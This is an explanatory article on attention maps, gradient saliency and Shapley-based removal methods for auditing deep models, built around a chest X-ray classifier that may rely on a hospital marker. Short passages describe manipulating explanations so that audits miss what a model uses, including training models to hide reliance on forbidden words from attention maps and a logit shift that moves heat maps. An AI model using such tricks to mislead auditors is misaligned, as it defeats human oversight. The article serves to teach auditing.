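# Attention maps, gradient saliency and Shapley values as tools for auditing deep models

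## What auditors ask of an explanation and what each method needs

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. They are useful mainly for deep neural networks, which compute their outputs with millions of numerical parameters that no person can read as reasons. Auditors (regulators, hospital safety staff, outside researchers) use the scores to check whether a model relies on the evidence it should. Most of this work uses three families of technique. Attention maps display weights that a transformer, one type of neural network, computes on the way to its output. Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Removal methods withhold parts of the input and record how the output changes. The best known of them use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint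 result among the players who produced it.

### One audit and four questions

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The classifier did well in tests at the hospitals that supplied its training images. An auditor suspects that it did so partly by recognising which hospital an image came from.

The suspicion has precedent. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on X-rays from two US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to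 guessing. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The team then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they rest on only 39 positive images, but the pattern is what we would expect if the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

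The team trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because those maps explain only the hospital-naming network, they don't show whether the pneumonia network used the token. Covering the token would also have revealed little, because in a sample of NIH images, any one of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

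An auditor could ask four things about the classifier on offer, and they call for different evidence.

An auditor may ask which features drove a model's prediction for a single patient. The answer is a set of scores for how much each part of the image, such as the corner or the lower left lung, contributed. Researchers call this a local explanation, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

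To find out whether the output would change if a feature changed, the auditor has to test it by painting over the token, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Scores can suggest which test to run, but they can't replace it. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits diseases into normal X-rays. Adding one disease changed every tested model's predictions for all the other diseases too. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. An auditor can infer a shortcut from this only to the extent that the tool changes nothing else in the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from causal analysis, which concerns what would follow from an intervention on the feature itself. Blanking the token shows what the model does with those pixels, but not what score the patient would have received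 at another hospital, where the scanner and image processing would also have differed.

An auditor may ask whether a model uses a forbidden feature at all. One clear case is enough to show that it does, but ruling it out would require covering every input the model might meet. Forbidden features can also appear in the middle of an image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) gives the example of the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model can learn to detect the drain and miss the patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones it most needs to find.

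An auditor may ask whether two models of different design rely on the same evidence. A hospital that distrusts one classifier may consider replacing it with another. The same paper on chest drains cites a comparison across four X-ray collections in which no architecture was consistently robust to a change of dataset, so changing the design is not enough by itself. The hospital needs to compare the evidence the two models use, with scores that mean the same thing for both.

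### The terms

A feature is a unit of input that receives a score, such as the age column in a table of patient records, or a pixel or patch in an X-ray. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that the auditor's features can differ from the model's. For example, a text model may work on long vectors of numbers while the explanation scores whole words. For the X-ray audit, it makes sense to treat the token as one feature, since its score would otherwise be spread over many pixels.

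An attribution is a set of such scores for one output, with one score per feature. If a method gives the token +0.30 and the left lung +0.05, then by that method's measure the token raised the output six times as much as the lung did.

An auditor also needs to know which output an explanation refers to. Many classifiers first compute a raw number for each class, the logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Logits of 2 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, because this conversion (the softmax function) depends only on the differences between logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023) used this property for an attack in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added the same quantity to all the logits of a standard image network, based on the upper left corner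 of the image, which left every probability unchanged. The highlighted area in heat maps computed from the logits moved to that corner, whatever the picture showed, while heat maps computed from the probabilities did not change. An auditor looking for reliance on a corner marker would have seen it in the logit heat maps, even though the added quantity had no effect on any prediction.

Probabilities are not necessarily the better choice. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) presents both the view that the logits are the real output and the probabilities a convenient way to display them, and the view that the logits are only a step in the calculation. In the tests of *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), some methods did better on probabilities and others on logits. An audit report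 should at least state whether it used probabilities or logits.

Scores also need a baseline, the reference input or distribution of inputs against which a method explains an output. The baseline stands for the absence of information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows how easily a baseline can be badly chosen. A blood sugar of zero, for example, would be fatal rather than neutral. If a patient's reading were zero, a method that compares it with a baseline of zero would find no difference and give the feature no score. Likewise, against a black baseline, black pixels in an image score nothing even when they make up the object. An audit with that baseline would miss a marker printed in black, though it would pick up a bright metal token.

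Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. If the classifier relies on the token and the heat map highlights the lungs, the map is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the token would look absurd to a radiologist, but it is the one the auditor needs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights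 have nothing to do with how the model works.

In practice, a plausible heat map does not reliably indicate a correct decision. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays and measured how far each heat map concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this concentration separated correct from mistaken positive calls with an AUC of 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, which is close to guessing. The models' own confidence margins had AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660. At a site in Vietnam, the convolutional network's maps were informative (0.618), though still less so than its confidence. The study tests whether plausible maps go with correct decisions. It does not test faithfulness, because a faithful map of a wrong diagnosis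 may well concentrate on the lungs.

### Three families of method

A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or image patches, and lets each piece draw information from the others. An attention weight, between 0 and 1, is the share of this information that one piece draws from another. An attention map displays these weights as if they were importance scores. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, gives the example of a model that answers the question "Where is Sandra?" from a short text and puts its largest weight on the word "garden", where Sandra went. That weight does not by itself show that the word produced the answer.

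An experiment on X-rays shows why that step needs its own evidence. A transformer computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, each in a component called a head. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found one head that gave more weight to the corner where hospitals stamp text than to the middle of the picture in 62% of 200 X-rays. When they painted realistic tissue over the stamp, the weight shifted towards the lungs. They then switched the same head off in a classifier of chest diseases. The predicted label changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had given more weight to the corner and for 5.2% of the rest, so switching it off mattered no more for the first group. Muhumuza and Kalenzi think that other heads carry the same information, and that the classifier may still use it. Their figures fit equally well with the possibility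 that the head's weight on the corner has no effect on the diagnosis, and the attention weights can't show which explanation is right.

Gradient saliency computes a gradient for each pixel, which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. The result is a map the same size as the image. The basic version needs only one backward pass through the network, from output to input. Later variants average gradients over noisy copies of the image or accumulate them along a path from a baseline. Grad-CAM, common in medical imaging, combines gradients with the network's internal feature maps. All of these methods need a differentiable model, one whose output responds smoothly to its input.

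Removal methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of the input at a time and measures how far the output falls. LIME hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP methods use Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods differ in only three choices: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they condense the results into scores. Game theory is relevant only to the last choice, and it is optional. Occlusion, for example, works on any model but has no game-theoretic justification. Integrated gradients does draw on game theory, but it needs access to the model's gradients.

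### What each family requires

| Family | What the auditor must have | Convolutional network | Transformer | Boosted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Attention layers and their weights | No | Yes, with exceptions among newer designs | No |
| Gradient saliency | A differentiable model and its gradients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removal methods, including Shapley values | Queries alone, plus a rule for withholding features | Yes | Yes | Yes |

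Attention methods do not work on many transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on a convolutional network and seven image transformers. The gradient and removal methods ran on all eight models. The two attention methods ran on only one transformer, because they read their scores from a single table of weights linking a summary position to the whole image, which the other six lack. Gradient methods fail on the boosted tree, which adds up many small decision trees. Each small tree splits patients at thresholds, so the model's output stays flat between thresholds and jumps at them. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

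Each method requires a certain level of access to the model. Black-box access means permission only to send inputs and see outputs, which is usually what a hospital has when it rents a classifier over the internet. White-box access also includes permission to read the weights, internal activations and gradients, and people disagree about how much of it auditors should get. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) uses "white box" differently, to describe a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a small decision tree. An auditor may have only black-box access to such a model.

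Black-box access also varies in how much of the output the auditor sees. If the service returns probabilities, the auditor can recover the logits, except for an unknown constant common to all of them. If it returns only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the auditor sees no effect from covering the token unless the label changes.

### Why a common procedure matters

Suppose the hospital has three candidates: a convolutional network, a transformer, and a boosted tree that uses a table of image measurements and the patient's record. If the auditor used gradients for the first, attention for the second and the tree's built-in importance scores for the third, they could not tell whether a difference in the results came from the models or the methods. For this reason, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) argues for methods that work on any model, since their scores have the same meaning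 across model families.

A method that runs on both models may still be unsuitable for comparing them. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM's concentration scores tracked those of SHAP well for the convolutional network (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79). For the transformer, they hardly tracked SHAP or LIME at all (0.08 to 0.22), although SHAP and LIME agreed fairly well with each other. A reader who compared only the Grad-CAM maps might have attributed differences to the transformer that were partly due to Grad-CAM working poorly on transformers.

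Removal methods avoid this dependence on internal structure, but they have drawbacks. Many estimate their scores from random samples, so two runs can differ, as *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes. They also need features that the models share. The token is a patch for the two networks and at best a column in the tree's table, so the auditor has to define "hospital marker" in a way that suits all three models before comparing them.

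Even then, two models that make the same predictions may get different scores. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models with identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5, and most of the disagreement was between model types, such as trees and linear models. SHAP may be right to explain such models differently, because models that agree on a finite set of patients can still be different functions. Two classifiers could give the same answer for every patient at the two training hospitals, one relying on the token and the other on the lungs, and then disagree at the third. Jacovi and Goldberg record a common assumption that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, which would imply that a method that explains them differently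 is unfaithful. That assumption can fail when the predictions have been compared on only a finite set of patients.

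## Attention maps: how they are built and whether they explain predictions

An auditor with white-box access can read attention weights from a transformer, because the network computes them for every input. The weights describe one step of the calculation. How much the auditor can learn from them about a prediction depends on what the network mixes at that step and what it does with the result.

### How a transformer computes a weight

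The network represents each token (a word, part of a word or an image patch) as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Each head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head compares that position's query with the key of every token. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The head divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores moderate. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

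α_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q · k_u / √d)

Here q is the query, k_t is the key of token t, and the sum runs over all tokens u. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ α_t v_t. Queries and keys therefore determine how much of each token's value enters the output, but not what that value contains.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the softmax weights are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 0, 3 and −1, the output is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5. An attention map of this head would highlight the first token, which adds nothing to the output. The second token adds 0.6 and the third subtracts 0.1, but the map cannot show that the third token lowers the output because softmax weights are never negative.

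The first token still affects the output in a sense, because it takes up 70% of the weight. If the head dropped it and rescaled the other two weights to sum to one, they would become two thirds and one third, and the output would rise to 1.67. Whether this counts as influence depends on how one removes a token, which also matters for Shapley values.

### From weights to a map

A head produces a table of weights, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. For a classifier, analysts usually take the row for a special summary position whose final vector feeds the classification. A layer with several heads has one such row per head. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes the two most common ways to merge these rows, which are to average them or to take the highest weight any head gives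 each token. The two methods can rank tokens differently. If a second head gave the three tokens weights of 0.1, 0.65 and 0.25, the average would rank the second token highest, while the maximum would rank the first token highest.

Merging layers is harder because, after the first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents its own token alone. A large weight on position 5 in layer 10 is therefore a weight on a mixture of tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace this mixture back to the input. Rollout first averages the heads of each layer into one table A. Because a transformer layer adds its output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, rollout then adds the identity matrix I, which represents each position passing its content to itself, and halves the sum so that each row still adds up to one. It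 then multiplies the resulting tables, (A + I)/2, from layer to layer.

Suppose a model has two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, position 1 gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to position 2, while position 2 gives 0.4 to position 1 and 0.6 to itself. In the second layer, position 1 gives 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to position 2. After the adjustment, the first layer's rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and the second layer's row for position 1 is (0.9, 0.1). Rollout then attributes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44 of position 1's final content to token 2, although the weight in the last layer alone is 0.2.

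Rollout corrects for mixing across layers, but it ignores the values, so in the three-token example it would still favour the token with value 0. It also assumes every layer keeps exactly half of the old content, and it gives the same map whichever class the auditor asks about.

Two variants also take the value vectors into account. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. For the three tokens, this gives 0, 0.6 and 0.1, which ranks the second token highest but loses the third token's minus sign.

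Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, used gradients to make the map specific to a class. They start with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. For every head, they multiply the relevance scores by the gradient of the chosen class with respect to the attention weights. They keep only the positive products, average them over the heads, add the identity matrix, and multiply across layers as in rollout. A simplified version uses the attention weights in place of relevance scores. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the token's value, so the products are 0, 0.6 and −0.1, and the final scores are 0, 0.6 and 0. The first token now scores 0, but the method needs gradients as well as weights, and it discards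 evidence against the class.

### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

The three-token example shows that attention can mislead, but not that it often does in trained models. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether it does in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and keep a state for each word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions. They reasoned that if attention faithfully explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

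The first test compared attention with two other scores for each word: the gradient of the output and the change in the output from deleting the word. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they agree on half. Across datasets and classes, the average correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion. The correlation between gradients and deletion was higher, usually by more than 0.2.

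When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the correlation was lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information across words. Its state at the word "waste", for example, can carry information from the whole review, so a weight on that state is not a weight on that word.

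In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of the trained network. One negative film review had its largest weight on "waste", and the model put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed that output by a median of 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and changing the weights did change the prediction.

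Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set selected weights in text classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. Larger weights tended to matter more, but the relationship was noisy, and gradient-based rankings often predicted the effect of an erasure better than weight size did. Because the remaining weights are rescaled, the test does not measure a token's contribution to the sum. In the three-token example, erasing the first weight moves the output from 0.5 to 1.67 even though that token's value is 0.

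Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with altered weights. They argued that the component that computes attention weights is trained with the rest of the network, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, do not come from any model that could exist. They also argued that the search for alternative weights had too much freedom. An average IMDb film review has 179 words, and a two-class model reduces the 179 weights to one number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. They added that an explanation does not become false because another one exists.

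Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On the two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. If a model does not need its attention layer, finding that shuffled weights make no difference is not evidence about attention in general, so they dropped those datasets.

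The second test retrains the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights were fairly stable on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) but varied a good deal on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. That variation makes the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less surprising, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights as an explanation.

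In the third test, the recurrent network's attention weights guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. The fourth test trains a complete adversarial model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores. In the last row, the guiding weights come from an adversarial model.

| Network and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
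|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

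The simpler network performed better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights pick out words that are useful for the task. But the simpler network is not the model under audit, and its success does not show that the recurrent network relied on those words for a given prediction, which faithfulness requires.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models provide evidence for both sides. They measured how far each model's attention weights were from the original's, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On IMDb, a model at an average distance of 0.615 still scored 0.905, as good as the original. On diabetes, the score dropped to 0.690 for a model at a distance of 0.646. Models with very different attention and nearly the same predictions therefore exist for some tasks, though they are harder to find than the earlier search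 suggested. Except on anaemia, the simpler network performed poorly when it used the adversarial models' attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that their results should give pause to anyone looking for the single faithful one. Auditors need faithful explanations, and on faithfulness the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

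Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. Most papers in the debate wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, which gradient and deletion methods are designed to measure. These methods typically account for the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point on it. Attention takes slightly less computation, but a gradient needs only one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also warned against generalising from text classifiers. Translation models perform much worse when their attention weights are made equal, so attention may be more informative there.

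Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little attention on a set of forbidden words while still relying on those words for their predictions. This finding matters more to auditors than to model developers, because a vendor who knows that an auditor will read the attention maps could do the same.

One weakness of the correlation test is that it treats gradients and deletion as the standard. Jain and Wallace conceded that neither is ground truth. According to Lopardo and colleagues' summary, Neely and colleagues (2021) argued that agreement between methods should not count as evidence for any of them unless the right answer is known.

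### What the algebra shows

Lopardo and colleagues studied a small transformer for judging sentiment, with one attention layer and a linear final layer. They worked out what each method computes in terms of the model's parameters, without choosing a standard to judge the methods against.

With one head, their formula for the gradient with respect to token t has two terms. Write w for the weights of the final layer and W_v and W_k for the matrices that produce values and keys:

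gradient_t = α_t W_vᵀ wᵀ + (α_t / √d) × w(v_t − Σ_s α_s v_s) × W_kᵀ q

The first term is the effect of a small change in the token through its value, and the second is the effect through its key, which alters the token's share of the attention. Both terms contain α_t, which explains why gradients and attention correlate to some extent in simple models. They also contain w, which attention maps leave out.

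In the three-token example, with w equal to 1, the effect of slightly raising a token's score is α_t(v_t − 0.5), which gives −0.35, 0.5 and −0.15. More attention to the first token would lower the output because it would take attention away from the second. The first term of the gradient is proportional to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three tokens. A small change in the first token's value would therefore move the output more than the same change in either of the others, even though its present value contributes nothing. Bastings and Filippova call the effect of a small change "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for the effect of the actual input.

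For LIME, the removal method that fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly reduced texts, the formula is an approximation for long documents. LIME replaces each removed word with a placeholder token. The score of a word at position t is then roughly

1.5 × w(α_t v_t − α_h v_h)

where α_h and v_h are the weight and value that the placeholder would have at that position. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the score is proportional to weight times value, the quantity that is 0, 0.6 and −0.1 in the example. If the placeholder would contribute as much as the word did, LIME gives the word a score near zero, so the choice of placeholder matters.

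The clearest case against reading attention weights alone is when w v_t = 0. The final layer then cancels everything token t supplied, so the token's value doesn't reach the prediction, however large its attention weight is. The weight also drops out of LIME's formula. It remains in the plain gradient, but a common variant multiplies the gradient by the token's input vector. The first term then becomes α_t w v_t, which is zero, so the weight drops out of that term. In a worked example from a review, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word while the other methods disagreed, though all of them gave "questionable" a high score.

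This proves that attention maps omit parts of the calculation that gradients and LIME include, but not that gradients or LIME give the right answer. The model also lacks the depth, skip connections and non-linear steps of a working transformer, and the derivation for LIME assumes that no word occurs twice. Lopardo and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to analyse, since approximation errors can accumulate from layer to layer. However, some results for other transformers also suggest that attention maps can omit parts of the calculation. Lopardo and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who studied transformers that learn to match nested brackets and found that a layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the model remains highly accurate.

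### Attention sinks

Large transformers often have tokens that, like the first token of the worked example, draw a large share of attention while carrying little information. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token of the text receives the highest weight in 98% of heads. In the older language model BERT, the sinks are structural markers such as the one that separates sentences. In image transformers, they are often patches of plain background.

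A widely discussed explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so some tokens must receive weight even when none are relevant to a given position. If that weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to that position's vector.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that a head with an attention sink may be doing one of two things. In the first case, the sink's value vector is near zero and the head effectively does nothing. In the second, the value vector is of ordinary size and the head adds the same vector to many positions at once, which they call broadcasting. The attention map looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the value vectors and the head's output. In DINOv2, a large image transformer, they found sinks of the first kind mainly in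 early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and sinks of the second kind mainly in deeper layers.

They tested this interpretation by changing the sinks. Setting the value of a do-nothing sink to zero hardly changed the network's final description of the image. Giving that sink an ordinary value, or removing the attention to it, disrupted the description much more. For broadcasting sinks, setting the value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the value of a sink from a different image had a much smaller one. The vector that these heads broadcast is therefore largely the same from image to image, so even a sink that affects the calculation may reveal little about the particular picture.

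Where sinks appear depends partly on the architecture. Some image transformers include registers, extra positions that belong to no part of the image. Fesser and colleagues found that registers take over most of the sinks' attention but that both kinds of computation continue there. When they added gates that can switch a head off, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, while broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Such a design choice could therefore give two models quite different attention maps even if they rely on the same evidence.

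Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used test images in which a box marks the object the question is about, and counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times its equal share of attention. In seven of the ten models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four sinks per image, which together received 66% of that attention.

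The cause lay mostly in their language models. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B process images with the same component but use different language models, and sinks held 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. An image token became a sink when its key pointed in the same direction as the key of the text token that is the language model's own sink. When Zhang and colleagues copied that key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the image attention.

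They then edited the keys to remove the sinks. In the four models that have sinks and use full attention in every layer, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The attention went back to the text sink, not to the object. Before the edit, the most attended image token was never inside the box around the object. Afterwards, it was inside the box in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The sinks had held 29% to 77% of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output, so the raw map had mostly shown tokens that the model barely used.

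Even a cleaned attention map does not show how much the object matters to the model's answer. When Zhang and colleagues redirected the freed attention to the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same.

The Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and the text sink is often too far away, so image tokens act as sinks instead. These sinks have values of ordinary size, and editing them changed the models' outputs without making the map clearer. An auditor therefore can't assume that every sink does nothing and delete it.

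### Models without attention layers

Mamba models process long sequences using layers that keep a running state instead of attention layers. At each step, a Mamba layer shrinks or keeps parts of the old state, adds the new input and reads out a result. For a single channel (one of the many number sequences that the layer processes side by side), the update is h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t and the result is y_t = C_t h_t. The model computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the input, so what the state retains depends on the input.

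Ali, Zimerman and Wolf pointed out in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) that these steps unroll into a weighted sum of all the inputs so far. The weight of input j in output i is C_i × A_i × … × A_{j+1} × B_j. If every A is 0.5 and every B and C is 1, the third output is 0.25 x_1 + 0.5 x_2 + x_3. The numbers 0.25, 0.5 and 1 serve as attention weights, and an analyst can draw them as a map or apply rollout to them.

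Mamba's attention tables differ from transformer attention weights in ways that matter for a comparison. Their values can be negative and do not sum to one. There are also far more tables. A small Mamba image model has 384 channels per layer, each combining several tables, where a similar transformer has three heads. The tables also exclude the layer's gates and convolution, so Ali and colleagues had to modify the method of Chefer and colleagues to account for the gates.

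They tested the result by blacking out each map's highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. The gradient-weighted maps scored 16.6 for Mamba and 15.4 for a transformer, where lower is better. When they blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels first, the scores were 39.6 and 48.1, where higher is better. They caution that these scores cannot be used to judge which model is easier to explain, and that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to black patches.

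Other researchers wrote new rules for passing relevance backwards through Mamba layers. MambaLRP treats the selection terms as constants, while *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) gives them their own share of the relevance. MambaLIFT explains the difference between a class's logit for the image and its logit for a reference image, and it needs a rule for dividing credit when two changing quantities are multiplied. Suppose a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, so their product rises from 2 to 15. The change in a alone accounts for 4 of the increase and the change in b alone for 3. The remaining 6 comes from both changing together, and MambaLIFT splits it equally, giving a 7 and b 6 in total. These are the Shapley values for that one product, but the finished explanation does not give Shapley values for the whole network.

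On VMamba, a Mamba model for images, MambaLIFT's scores added up to the logit difference almost exactly. MambaLRP's scores should add up to the logit itself, but missed it by a median of 31% on the smaller version of VMamba and 19% on the larger. This is partly because VMamba contains more additive constants than the model MambaLRP was designed for, and such constants cancel in a difference. A correct total is also a weak test, since one of the four faults that Kakati and Puhan planted in their own code left the totals intact. MambaLIFT ranked pixels more faithfully than MambaLRP on both versions of VMamba in tests that replaced pixels with the average colour, but its advantage was no longer clear when the tests used blurred pixels.

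This work shows that attention-style explanations can extend to new architectures, but each architecture needs a new derivation. An auditor who compares attention maps from a transformer and a Mamba model would be comparing two different quantities, even though both are called attention.

### What attention maps are still good for

Attention weights describe how a transformer moves information between positions, so they suit questions about that process. Despite their criticism, Bastings and Filippova call the role of attention a legitimate research subject and point to studies that identified heads with distinct functions. Research on attention sinks also used the weights this way, although it had to examine the values as well. In early translation models, attention maps often lined up words with their translations, but Ding and colleagues (2019) later got better alignments from gradient-based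 saliency. Attention can also help people directly. Strout and colleagues (2019) found that readers completed a task faster with highlights from attention that the researchers had trained to match human judgements. This study tested whether the highlights were useful to readers, and a map can be useful without being faithful to the model.

Attention maps can also help people choose which part of an image to examine next. Zhang and colleagues had each model enlarge the most attended part of the picture when it became uncertain about its answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged part missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and in 10% after they removed the sinks. Across the models and benchmarks where they tried both, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points with raw maps and 4.1 with cleaned ones. An auditor could similarly use a cleaned map to decide which region of an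 X-ray to cover first, and then rely on the change in the output as the evidence.

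## Gradient saliency: what input sensitivity measures and where it fails

Unlike an attention weight, a gradient reflects the whole calculation from input to output. But it measures the effect of a very small change to the input, and audits usually concern large changes, such as covering a token in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers have modified the gradient in several ways to address this, and each modification involves choices that affect the scores.

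### The plain gradient

Write S(x) for the output that the auditor wants to explain, such as the pneumonia logit, where x is the list of pixel values x_1, x_2 and so on. The score of pixel i is the partial derivative

gradient_i = ∂S/∂x_i

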